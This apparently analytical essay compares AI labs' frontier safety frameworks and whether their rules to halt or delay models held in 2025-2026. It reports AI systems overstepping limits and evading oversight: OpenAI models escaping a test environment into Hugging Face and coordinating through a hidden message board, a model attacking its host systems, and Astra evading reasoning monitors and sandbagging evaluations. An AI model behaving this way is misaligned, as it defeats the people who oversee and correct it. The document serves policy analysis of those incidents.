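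The new labels also sound weaker than the rules behind them. Meta "will only continue development" of a critical model if it has finished its risk assessments and put in place safeguards that it has shown reduce the risk to moderate or lower. This is stricter than OpenAI's halt on this point, which can end as soon as the company has written a standard. However, Meta's table of tiers has a second version of the rule, which allows development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". That version is also a prohibition, but it would be much harder to breach because Meta chooses the level.

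Under its security rules, Meta promises tighter control of the weights for both high and critical models. Oddly, it qualifies this promise only for critical models, the most dangerous tier, where it applies "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk run the process and together assign a model to a tier. One passage lets either of them approve its deployment, but another passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. They also confirm any change to the framework, and the Chief AI Officer supervises the Director. Naming these posts makes responsibility clearer than Google DeepMind's "appropriate governance function" does, but it doesn't make either officer independent. The board oversees compliance in general, but Meta gives it no specific power over a release.

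Meta has no competitor clause. It measures most cyber dangers against what attackers could do without frontier AI, so a rival's careless release does not raise the threshold for judging Meta's own model dangerous. Google DeepMind uses a similar baseline for its misuse CCLs but takes rivals into account when deciding whether to accept the risk.

#### What Meta's numbers do

Meta's most useful number is a threshold in its cyber tests, because reaching it has a definite consequence, though only a delay for more testing. The company gives a model simple hacking puzzles and measures how often it solves one at least once in ten attempts. A model that scores below 75% in every category of puzzle counts as moderate or lower. A model that scores 75% or more in any category counts provisionally as high, and Meta will not go ahead with the planned deployment until the model has taken harder tests.

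Meta is less definite about the numbers that affect the final decision. On a test of dangerous biology questions, it wants at least 80% of answers to be refusals or otherwise safe, and at least 40% when testers use typical jailbreaks. It calls these figures an "illustrative example" and describes its limits for dishonesty and misaligned behaviour the same way.

Meta's framework is more exact than Google DeepMind's about automated research. Both refer to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but Google DeepMind's does not define the phrase. Meta's suggests a test in which AI would have to master new benchmarks in several fields within six months of their publication, and do this at least twice in each field within 18 months. An outsider could check that without access to Meta's models.

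### Whether xAI's limits forbade anything

xAI (2025) put two numerical limits on deployment in a framework dated 20 August 2025. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. They also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test that compares a model's neutral answers with the ones it gives under pressure to lie.

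These limits were precise but not strict. A model that lied 49% of the time would have met the second one. The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* also objects that the chosen test, MASK, has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. Attackers can ask more than once, which weakens the biology limit even though it looks tighter. If each rephrased question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 times would have a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of getting at least one. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that a low rate per question can still leave a high chance of success over many attempts.

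xAI called the limits "risk acceptance criteria", which implies that it would not deploy a model that failed them. A revision in December by xAI (2025) kept both numbers but allowed that the expected benefits of a release "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". The example was a model with dangerous hacking abilities that xAI might give to trusted defenders. That is a reasonable case, but the wording did not confine the exception to it. The limits had in effect become a decision right, however exact the numbers. Outsiders could at least have run MASK themselves and asked xAI to explain a bad result.

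The version that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June no longer contains numerical limits on test results. It replaces them with a general prohibition, under which xAI "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". The prohibition covers development, which the old limits did not, and it has no explicit exception for benefits. But xAI does not specify who determines that a risk is acceptable, and it refers to risk tiers without setting them out. Much of the new wording follows the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

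All three versions mention "risk owners", people responsible for particular risks. None gives their names or job titles, or says that they can block a release. The December text made them responsible for periodic audits, which the June text does not mention. xAI promises to document its risk assessments but does not promise to publish them, so it broke no clause of its framework when it launched Grok 4.5 in July without the usual safety document. Park (2026) describes the launch in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*.

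### Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and Cohere

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) contains the plainest promise to pause. The company commits to pausing both development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. The pause lasts "until the point at which mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk", so writing a new standard would not be enough to end it.

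Microsoft still judges for itself whether it has found such a risk. It rates models low, medium, high or critical and must bring them down to low or medium before release. The ratings depend partly on what a model adds to existing tools, including models whose weights anyone can download. If a rival published a dangerous model, Microsoft's next model could therefore get a lower rating, and the pause clause might never apply. Microsoft lists loss of control and harmful manipulation among the abilities it tracks but has not yet set thresholds for either.

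The executives in charge of AI governance "or their delegates" make the final decision. Staff must make the case to them that the model is at low or medium risk and that its marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Experts independent of the development team decide whether to bring in outside testers, which is a small separation of powers.

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets critical capability thresholds and tests models against them before deployment. A model meets the weapons threshold only if it provides help beyond what public tools or research already offer, so the threshold may rise as other companies release better models. METR did not list Amazon or Cohere among the companies with conditions for halting development. Cohere was also missing from METR's lists of companies that commit to testing at set intervals or to drawing out a model's full abilities. METR listed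 all twelve companies, including Cohere, under accountability.

METR credited NVIDIA with conditions for halting development. NVIDIA screens its models with a preliminary risk assessment and also has a more detailed one. It defines a frontier model as one that "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence". Any duty that applies only to frontier models would therefore not cover a model that only equals a rival's best, however dangerous both are. Meta used nearly the same definition until April 2026. It now also counts any model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that doesn't depend on other companies' models.

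### The main frameworks side by side

| Company | Strongest prohibition | Final decision-maker | Competitor clause | Typical aspirational phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delay a highly capable model as needed if no rival is close | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes: its duties to delay depend on what rivals have or do | "strive to avoid" |
| OpenAI | Halt development of a Critical model until a safeguard standard exists | Chief executive or a designee; the board may reverse | Yes: it may lower safeguards if a rival is careless, and must say so publicly | "when available and feasible" |
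| Google DeepMind | No external release at a capability level until the remaining risk is acceptable | "The appropriate governance function" | Partial: rivals' safeguards can count in decisions on misuse and security | "we aim to share relevant information" |
| Meta | No further development of a critical model until safeguards reduce the risk | Chief AI Officer, or in one passage the Director of Alignment and Risk | None | "outcomes we must strive to prevent" |
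| xAI | No development, release or use unless the risk is acceptable | Not specified | None | "aims to reduce the risk" |
| Microsoft | Pause development and deployment if a risk cannot be sufficiently mitigated | Executive officers or their delegates | Partial: available models can lower a risk rating | "we intend to move" |

### Numbers, rivals and deciders

Precise numerical thresholds rarely come with firm consequences. xAI first set exact limits with a broad exception, then dropped the limits and wrote a firmer rule. Microsoft's pause clause is firm, but its thresholds are described only in words, which the company says "offer important flexibility". Meta's 75% threshold only requires the company to run another test. OpenAI comes closest to combining a precise number with a firm consequence, since a fivefold acceleration of AI progress over several months would trigger its halt, though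 OpenAI decides when the halt ends.

This is probably because a company gives up most of its discretion when it ties a strict rule to an exact number. If the trigger is vague, the company can promise to stop and still expect to decide whether it ever has to. Not every vague threshold is a trick, though, because nobody knows which test score marks the point where a model becomes catastrophically dangerous.

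The column on competitor clauses also understates how much rivals matter. If a company's definition of danger depends on what others have released, it does not need an explicit competitor clause. Microsoft can reach much the same result through a risk rating, and NVIDIA through the definition of a frontier model, without announcing that it has relaxed a safeguard.

None of the four companies says that anyone outside its management must approve a release. Outsiders would also struggle to detect most breaches, because the rules depend on judgements that the companies make in private. Meta's duty to publish preparedness reports is the clearest exception, although Meta has promised them only "in a timely manner".

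## Did the rules against training or releasing models hold?

The clearest tests of the prohibitions in safety frameworks come from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI replaced its first limit on releases just before its models reached it. Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before applying it, and later dropped a research threshold that it was struggling to show its models had not reached. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on a dangerous model called Astra, but it is unclear from the dates whether its halt rule took effect. That November, Anthropic announced a training delay of at least six weeks, nine months after dropping the rule that might have required one.

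### OpenAI's limit at "medium"

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), rated each model low, medium, high or critical in several categories of risk, once without safeguards and once with them. Its rule for release limited deployment to models that scored "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. It allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below with safeguards, and it had no clause about competitors.

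The rule on development also applied to forecast risks. In one of the framework's worked examples, a new prompting technique leads staff to expect that a model will have critical cyber ability within six months, once it finishes training. OpenAI would then have to pause training that model until it had safeguards that would bring the risk back to "high". It could still do work that makes a model safer in the meantime.

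Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, replaced the limit at medium with the present requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The limit would soon have started to matter. OpenAI wrote in the same document that even without safeguards its best models could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could. By June OpenAI was preparing for models near the High threshold in biology, and in February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity.

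OpenAI said it was removing the terms "low" and "medium" because those levels "were not operationally involved" in its work. This explanation is odd, since the release rule depended on the term "medium", though the upper edge of medium was also the lower edge of high, so OpenAI could define the same threshold without it. But the rule itself also changed. Safeguards used to have to bring a dangerous model back below that threshold before release, whereas now OpenAI only has to judge the safeguards sufficient.

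Whether the old rule was stricter depends on how honestly OpenAI would have tested. Under the 2023 text, staff had to test the safeguarded model in the "worst known case", which ought to include jailbreaks, so that a model couldn't pass merely by refusing to answer. A conscientious tester could have made this test hard to pass.

OpenAI made the Critical rating easier to reach in cybersecurity and harder to reach in biology. In 2023, one way for a model to be rated Critical in cybersecurity was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which perhaps no model will ever do. Version 2 requires this only for many well-defended critical systems, so a model can reach Critical sooner. In biology, OpenAI dropped one of the old routes to Critical, which was meaningfully helping anyone create a known threat.

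The fairest label for OpenAI's limit is "changed before it applied". One could argue for "kept", since OpenAI released nothing above medium while the rule was in force, but by its own account no model had scored high, so the limit had never held one back. Critics still saw the change as a retreat. One, quoted by Fortune (2025), wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall that the company had updated the document and noted that it was not strictly required to.

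### ASL-3, eight days before its first use

In early May 2025, Anthropic's policy still barred the company from training or deploying a model that had crossed a capability threshold unless the required safeguards were in place. For chemical and biological weapons, the requirement was ASL-3, which included security measures meant to prevent theft of the model's weights. Under a footnote, these measures did not have to stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning roughly staff whom a capable government has recruited or coerced.

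On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended the footnote to exclude all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. It called this a minor revision. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 for the first time.

Insiders matter because they are already past most of the defences. Anthropic's October 2024 plans for ASL-3 included a programme against insider threats and security tests in which testers would play a dishonest employee, but Anthropic described those plans as "non-binding". The amendment removed the requirement that controls be good enough to stop a skilled employee, though many of the controls themselves could have stayed the same after 14 May.

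Anthropic had a major model close to launch, and if its security had fallen short of the standard, it would have had to either delay the launch or breach the standard. Nobody outside the company can tell whether its security did fall short. Holden Karnofsky later offered a more innocent explanation, that staff had never agreed on whether ASL-3 was supposed to stop sophisticated insiders. But the old footnote made an exception for a narrow group, which is naturally read to mean that the standard covered everyone else.

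The label is again "changed before it applied", though it is a close call. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, without having concluded that the model had crossed the threshold, so strictly speaking the condition had not been met even on the day of release. One could argue for "kept" because Opus 4 came out with the standard in force. The case for "disputed" is stronger, because a company about to launch a model knows roughly what it can do, and it is hard to treat a change made eight days before release as made in ignorance. "Kept" would be beyond dispute only if Anthropic showed that its security on 22 May also met the standard as it stood on 13 May.

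### The promise to pause and its escape footnote

In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models, or delay their release, whenever it lacked the safeguards that the policy required for them. When it rewrote the policy in October 2024, it said it was keeping its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

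Anthropic's rules always allowed for exceptions, which became broader over time. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe and AI would help in the defence. Anthropic would do this only in consultation with governments, and would publish its case as far as possible.

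A footnote in the 2024 version of Anthropic's framework covered a much more ordinary situation, in which another leading developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic said it might then lower the safeguards it required of itself, reasoning that its own models would add little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including from its own systems, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

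In 2025, a footnote in Anthropic's policy made its prohibition depend on what other developers did. Anthropic later described the old policy as firmer than that, writing in version 3.0 that the commitment had applied whatever other developers did.

The strength of the promise depended on how likely the footnote's exception was to apply. Several companies were developing similar models within months of one another. If a rival had reached a threshold with weak safeguards, Anthropic could have used the footnote, and it would have judged for itself whether the conditions were met. The rule would have been most likely to hold if Anthropic was well ahead of everyone else, or if its rivals were careful too. The present policy still requires a delay in those two situations.

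This partly explains why Anthropic's staff and critics disagree so sharply about what the company gave up. Employees who described the promise in conversation tended to leave out the footnote, while people who knew the footnote well, such as Williams and Freund, had never counted on a pause. Critics who felt misled have a fair complaint about those conversations and a weaker one about the text, although Anthropic could not have used the footnote without announcing that it was relaxing its safeguards and admitting that the world was in danger.

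Anthropic has kept part of that requirement. If it thinks the industry's overall risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers, it must explain in its Risk Report how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation.

Anthropic had withdrawn a trigger before. The 2023 policy would have required stronger safeguards for a model able to copy itself and survive on its own. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing and faster preparation, because it no longer thought that the ability, at the level it had first considered, called for ASL-3. The change may have been right, but it weakened a prohibition before any model had triggered it.

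### Claude Opus 4.6 and the research threshold

By 2025 the more pressing thresholds concerned AI research. In March that year Anthropic split its threshold for automated research into two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up progress. If a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explained how the company had reduced them.

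On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. In the same notice, it conceded that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. On 24 February, Anthropic replaced the threshold in version 3.0 of its safety framework and withdrew its general promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

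The new research threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, was higher than the old one. A model at roughly the level of an entry-level researcher had been close to the old threshold but was some way short of the new one. Anthropic wrote that it might make sense to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards, but it did not add one for research at that point.

On paper, Anthropic gained little by finding Opus 4.6 safely below the threshold, so it would be hasty to conclude that it did so to avoid expensive requirements. Crossing the threshold would immediately have required a document, and Anthropic had already promised, when it launched Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the same day as the finding. The expensive requirements applied at higher thresholds, where staff had come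 to expect that they would need protection against state-backed thieves.

Anthropic is unlikely to have drafted a comprehensive rewrite in two weeks, so the people who ruled on Opus 4.6 probably knew that the threshold would soon be removed. That gave them less reason to skew their ruling, but also less reason to work hard at getting it right.

The two clauses here deserve different labels. For the duty at AI R&D-4, "disputed" fits best. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had asked for a positive argument that each model was "sufficiently far" from its thresholds, and a company that can only just rule out a threshold has trouble making that argument. However, Anthropic did definitely rule the threshold out, and METR's later work on research acceleration shows how much honest experts can disagree about such questions. Someone who accepts the ruling would choose "changed before it applied".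 Someone impressed by the sabotage report might say that Anthropic kept the substance of the rule while denying that it applied.

Anthropic abandoned its general promise to pause before it had a model that the promise obliged it to hold back. It said that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace, but added that "this situation has not yet arisen". The decision supports Karnofsky's view that the rule would not have held the first time it required a major sacrifice, though it cannot show what would have happened if Anthropic had kept the rule.

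### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's rules came under a different kind of pressure in July 2026, when several of its models broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with a set of problems called ExploitGym.

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models also got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. At a security conference on 5 August, OpenAI's staff said that the AI agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving notes for one another on a message board that nobody at the company knew about. OpenAI had been monitoring only the work it considered riskiest.

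OpenAI believes, based on its own later tests, that the safeguards it was then using on its public products would have stopped the attack. It was not using them in the research systems where the attack began. Most of OpenAI's prohibitions concern release, and the model that harmed Hugging Face had not been released.

One prohibition did cover internal use. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before any large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cyber ability, and OpenAI had rated its leading models at the time High. If the models in the incident were at that level, and if running them in a large test counts as large-scale deployment, OpenAI arguably breached the rule. But the framework does not define "large-scale", and it is not clear that a test counts as a deployment, so the right label is "disputed". A clearer definition of large-scale deployment would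 probably have settled the question.

After the incident, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It then restored this work piece by piece under stricter controls. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI suspects that this stage of training, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, contributed to the behaviour. According to Forlini, this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety.

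The framework did not require those pauses. The two-week pause also covered some of the training of Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in but soon caused a separate alarm.

### What OpenAI stopped for Astra

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI's staff concluded that they could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra, and the company announced this the next day. Under the halt rule, a Critical rating would have stopped development until OpenAI had written a standard for the safeguards.

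OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, and let the others continue under closer monitoring. The pauses from the two events overlapped, and news reports often treated them as one. The table separates them by the reasons OpenAI gave.

| What OpenAI held back | When | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models with code execution or internet tools in research systems | From July, restored case by case | The Hugging Face incident |
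| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some for Astra | Two weeks after the incident | The Hugging Face incident |
| Astra work that fell short of new security controls | From 7 August; much of it still paused on 18 August | Astra's possible Critical rating |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August | Higher safety and security standards for training, which OpenAI linked to both events |
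| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September | No separate reason |

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and, in the same post, judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

On 18 August, OpenAI referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. Some reports went further. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* described the August slowdown as required by the framework, and Forlini wrote on the day of OpenAI's post that the company had already determined Astra to be a Critical risk. The difference matters because the halt applies to models that have reached Critical and does not mention models that might have.

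OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards during development for models that the company forecasts will reach Critical. That rule applied in August, and stopping work that lacked the safeguards was a reasonable way to comply. As far as outsiders can see, OpenAI followed the rule, and doing so seems to have been a burden. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also held back its largest run for weeks while it was preparing for a stock-market listing and a close rival was insisting that it had no need to slow down.

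### Was it a halt?

The rules did not hold in the ordinary sense of the word. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued throughout August, as did much other research and product work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) compared OpenAI with Anthropic at the time and concluded that "neither is stopping."

Whether OpenAI's rule required a halt is harder to settle. By the company's account, it never had Astra recorded as Critical while lacking the safeguards it thought Critical models need. It announced the rating and the sufficiency of the safeguards together. Its post of 1 September names two dangers the safeguards must address, people misusing the model and the model taking harmful actions of its own accord, and describes the protections against each. That could count as specifying a standard, although OpenAI published no general Critical standard that it would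 have to apply to the next model.

Critics reply, with good reason, that Astra's hacking ability predated 1 September. In the tests that OpenAI described that day, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. Earlier versions may have been able to do the same in August, while development continued. A rule that applies only once the company finishes its own assessment gives it an incentive to finish late. There is no sign that OpenAI deliberately delayed, and three and a half weeks is not long for tests of this kind, but it restarted its largest run four days before announcing the result.

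The halt rule therefore gets the label "disputed". A defender of OpenAI could reasonably say "kept", and "never tested" is also arguable, because the company slowed down before it had to and no forbidden period ever occurred. Calling the rule "breached" would require evidence that OpenAI privately concluded Astra was Critical while it still had no standard, and there is none.

OpenAI's 2023 text would have been harder to satisfy. It covered models "forecasted to reach" critical, so the doubts of 7 August might already have been enough to stop capabilities training. To end the restriction, the company would have needed working safeguards that brought the risk back down, not just a written standard. It would also have needed "dependable evidence" that the model would not start on critically dangerous tasks without explicit instructions. OpenAI did have some evidence of this by September. In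 a simulation of the hacking tests, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

#### The release rule

A separate rule forbids releasing Astra unless safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. OpenAI judged that they did, so by its own assessment it kept the rule. It did delay the release briefly, and at first only a small group of testers had access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

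OpenAI's published evidence is mixed. In its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but it still left other safeguards to catch about one request in twelve. One of those safeguards reads the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information into it. Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when told to. It could also deliberately underperform in evaluations without being noticed.

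OpenAI was open about this, and it found Astra better behaved than Sol overall. A reader could still label the release "disputed", because the company released its most dangerous model while one of the layers meant to contain it was getting weaker. The framework does not specify how much assurance is required, so "kept" here means that OpenAI followed its procedure and was satisfied with the result.

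#### Why OpenAI slowed down

The framework was probably only one reason for the pause. One of its rules gave OpenAI a term for the danger and a reason to announce it, but much of the pressure came from staff, regulators and an embarrassing break-in. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had just signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary.

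Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the slowdown. She argued that companies should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, and that no fixed delay will be right for every case. That is sensible, but it leaves the company to decide when it has had enough time. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, wanted "predictable" and "verifiable" pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. OpenAI is the only source for the dates of the Astra pauses.

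### Anthropic's delays without a rule

At the start of September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, although by then it no longer had a prohibition that would apply in such a situation. Two incidents in late July prompted the pause, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. On 14 August, the company had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The two statements can both be true, because Anthropic could choose to pause without being required to.

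The announcement of 30 November was larger and caused more confusion. Dario Amodei's essay that day described several kinds of delay, and some headlines merged them into one. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, begins with a paused release, for instance, and attaches the six weeks to it. The passages that Johnson and others quote from the essay make it possible to pull the decisions apart:

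- **Training.** Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.
- **Release.** It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers. Amodei gave no length for this pause.
- **Internal use.** It held back full internal deployment of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

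Anthropic delayed both training and release, in separate decisions and for somewhat different reasons. The release pause was about misuse, while the training delay was mainly to protect the next model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident or suspected incident prompted the training delay. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security "than we had at that time". It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

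That reasoning closely resembles the old promise to pause, which also tied the training of a stronger model to the readiness of its safeguards. But Anthropic chose this standard itself, at the time, and could drop it whenever it liked without amending anything. The duty to maintain ASL-3 did not force the release pause either, since it requires only classifiers as good as the company's first ones, and Amodei was describing a higher standard. The five outcome labels don't fit because there was no prohibition to keep or breach.

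It is uncertain how much the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter called Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that a pause announced so publicly would be risky to fake, because an employee would probably expose it. Outsiders cannot check either suggestion, but Anthropic had also already transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, mostly from the teams that build its models.

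ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company's shares closed 15.9% higher that day. This is weak evidence that the delay did the company little financial harm, because rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking were circulating at the same time. But it does count against the idea that investors will always punish a company for slowing down.

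Anthropic also faced public pressure to be more cautious. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day of its stock-market debut, and a statement from a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The delay may have been partly a response to this pressure. A company can do the right thing from mixed motives, but restraint that depends on such pressure may not last once the pressure eases.

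The November delay complicates both sides' positions in the argument over firm rules. Karnofsky expected that no frontier company would slow down significantly because of a voluntary policy, and no policy required this delay. Yet a company that can hold back its next model for six weeks without being required to might also have kept a promise to do so. Mowshowitz said he would admit his mistake if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. A six-week delay to one stage of training is arguably too short to count, and its cost is unknown.

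Amodei added another voluntary measure, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit. In proposals for legislation, he suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days and asked lawmakers to consider blocking the training or deployment of models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is roughly the rule Anthropic removed from its own policy in February, but it would bind every company.

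In the essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He did not say what test result or other evidence would convince the company.

The US government imposed some of the delays in 2026, and these should be counted separately from the voluntary ones. Over the summer it had Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. These interventions withdrew or withheld finished products, which none of the frameworks' prohibitions had clearly done.

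### Has anyone used a competitor clause?

No company publicly invoked a competitor clause in any of these cases. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", which implies that it had never needed its old escape footnote. Formal use of OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement. OpenAI made no such acknowledgement in its posts about Astra, and defended the release by citing its own safeguards.

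But competitors influenced the rules in another way. Anthropic amended its policy based on a forecast that a careless rival was likely to appear. It could have kept its promise to pause until one actually did, and then used the footnote. But it would have had to identify a developer that had passed a threshold, or was about to, without proper safeguards, and to admit publicly how dangerous the situation was. An amendment needed only the board's approval, after consulting the Trust, and an entry in the changelog. If amending a rule is easier than using its escape clause, a company under pressure has little reason to use the clause, and the conditions attached to it will rarely have any effect.

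A company can also leave a competitor clause unused because it doesn't need it. OpenAI can consider rivals' models in its ordinary assessment of safeguards without saying so, which means rivals' conduct may have influenced a release even if OpenAI never publicly invoked the clause.

The clauses can also lead to stronger safeguards, since Anthropic promises in one of them to try to match a rival's better safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced the monitoring behind its 30-minute rule for alarms. Within weeks Anthropic described a comparable system that automatically blocks suspicious actions and alerts a human. Anthropic presented this as a lesson from its own incidents, and perhaps it would have built the system without OpenAI's example. The two companies' safeguards moved in the same direction without anyone having to cite a clause.

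## Did companies carry out the tests and reports they promised?

Few prohibitions have applied so far, but duties to test and report come up several times a year, so there is more evidence of whether companies fulfilled them. Companies usually produced the documents they had promised, though often late. They did better with fixed dates than with reports due at a new model's release. Even reports published on time could be wrong. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 report missed that a safeguard had been off for part of the company's traffic since May 2025.

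### Anthropic's list of its own lapses

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, it reviewed how well it had followed the first version. It found four cases in which it had not met "the full letter" of the requirements, and made a change in response to each.

| What fell short | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| It finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit | Clarified how to count the interval, and extended it to six months |
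| It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without amending the policy, which arguably required an amendment | Rewrote the ambiguous passage |
| Some evaluations left out basic elicitation techniques | Began to track such gaps systematically |
| Tests in one domain were not designed to establish a sixfold scaling buffer | Noted the problem in the new policy, and relied on rough predictions |

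Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The missing techniques included letting the model reason in writing before it answers, and taking several answers and keeping the best. The scaling buffer was a safety margin, meant to make the tests give a warning while a model was still about one-sixth of the size at which it would be dangerous. Anthropic said its techniques could not yet predict capabilities well enough to set such a margin with confidence.

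The three-day delay is trivial, and Anthropic used the time to improve its elicitation. The missing techniques matter more, because a weak test can miss that a model has crossed a threshold, and then the prohibition never applies. The 2023 policy defined its thresholds by what a model could do with the best elicitation techniques Anthropic knew of. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had underestimated its models by much.

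Doubling the interval seems a large response to a three-day delay, though rushed testers do worse work. Anthropic said it had learned that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed a better way to track compliance. It made the policies more flexible by loosening two of the four requirements.

Outsiders would probably not have noticed any of these lapses if Anthropic had not listed them. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, and a company that published no such list would look more compliant than Anthropic regardless of whether it had kept its commitments.

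The 2024 rewrite also made procedures more important. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post written at the time, observed that the requirements for ASL-3 had moved from specific safeguards towards a general case that the safeguards were good enough. This made the quality of the company's checks very important, but the main check was a decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The post suggested strong outside auditing as a more ambitious alternative.

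### The promise to define the next level in advance

In 2023 Anthropic had defined safeguards only up to ASL-3. To keep its rules ahead of its models, it promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". A more precise version of the promise required it to define the ASL-4 tests before training any model past the warning threshold in the ASL-3 tests.

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force did not define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 version had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise to define ASL-4 had also covered "warning sign evaluations",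 which the current policy did not describe in detail.

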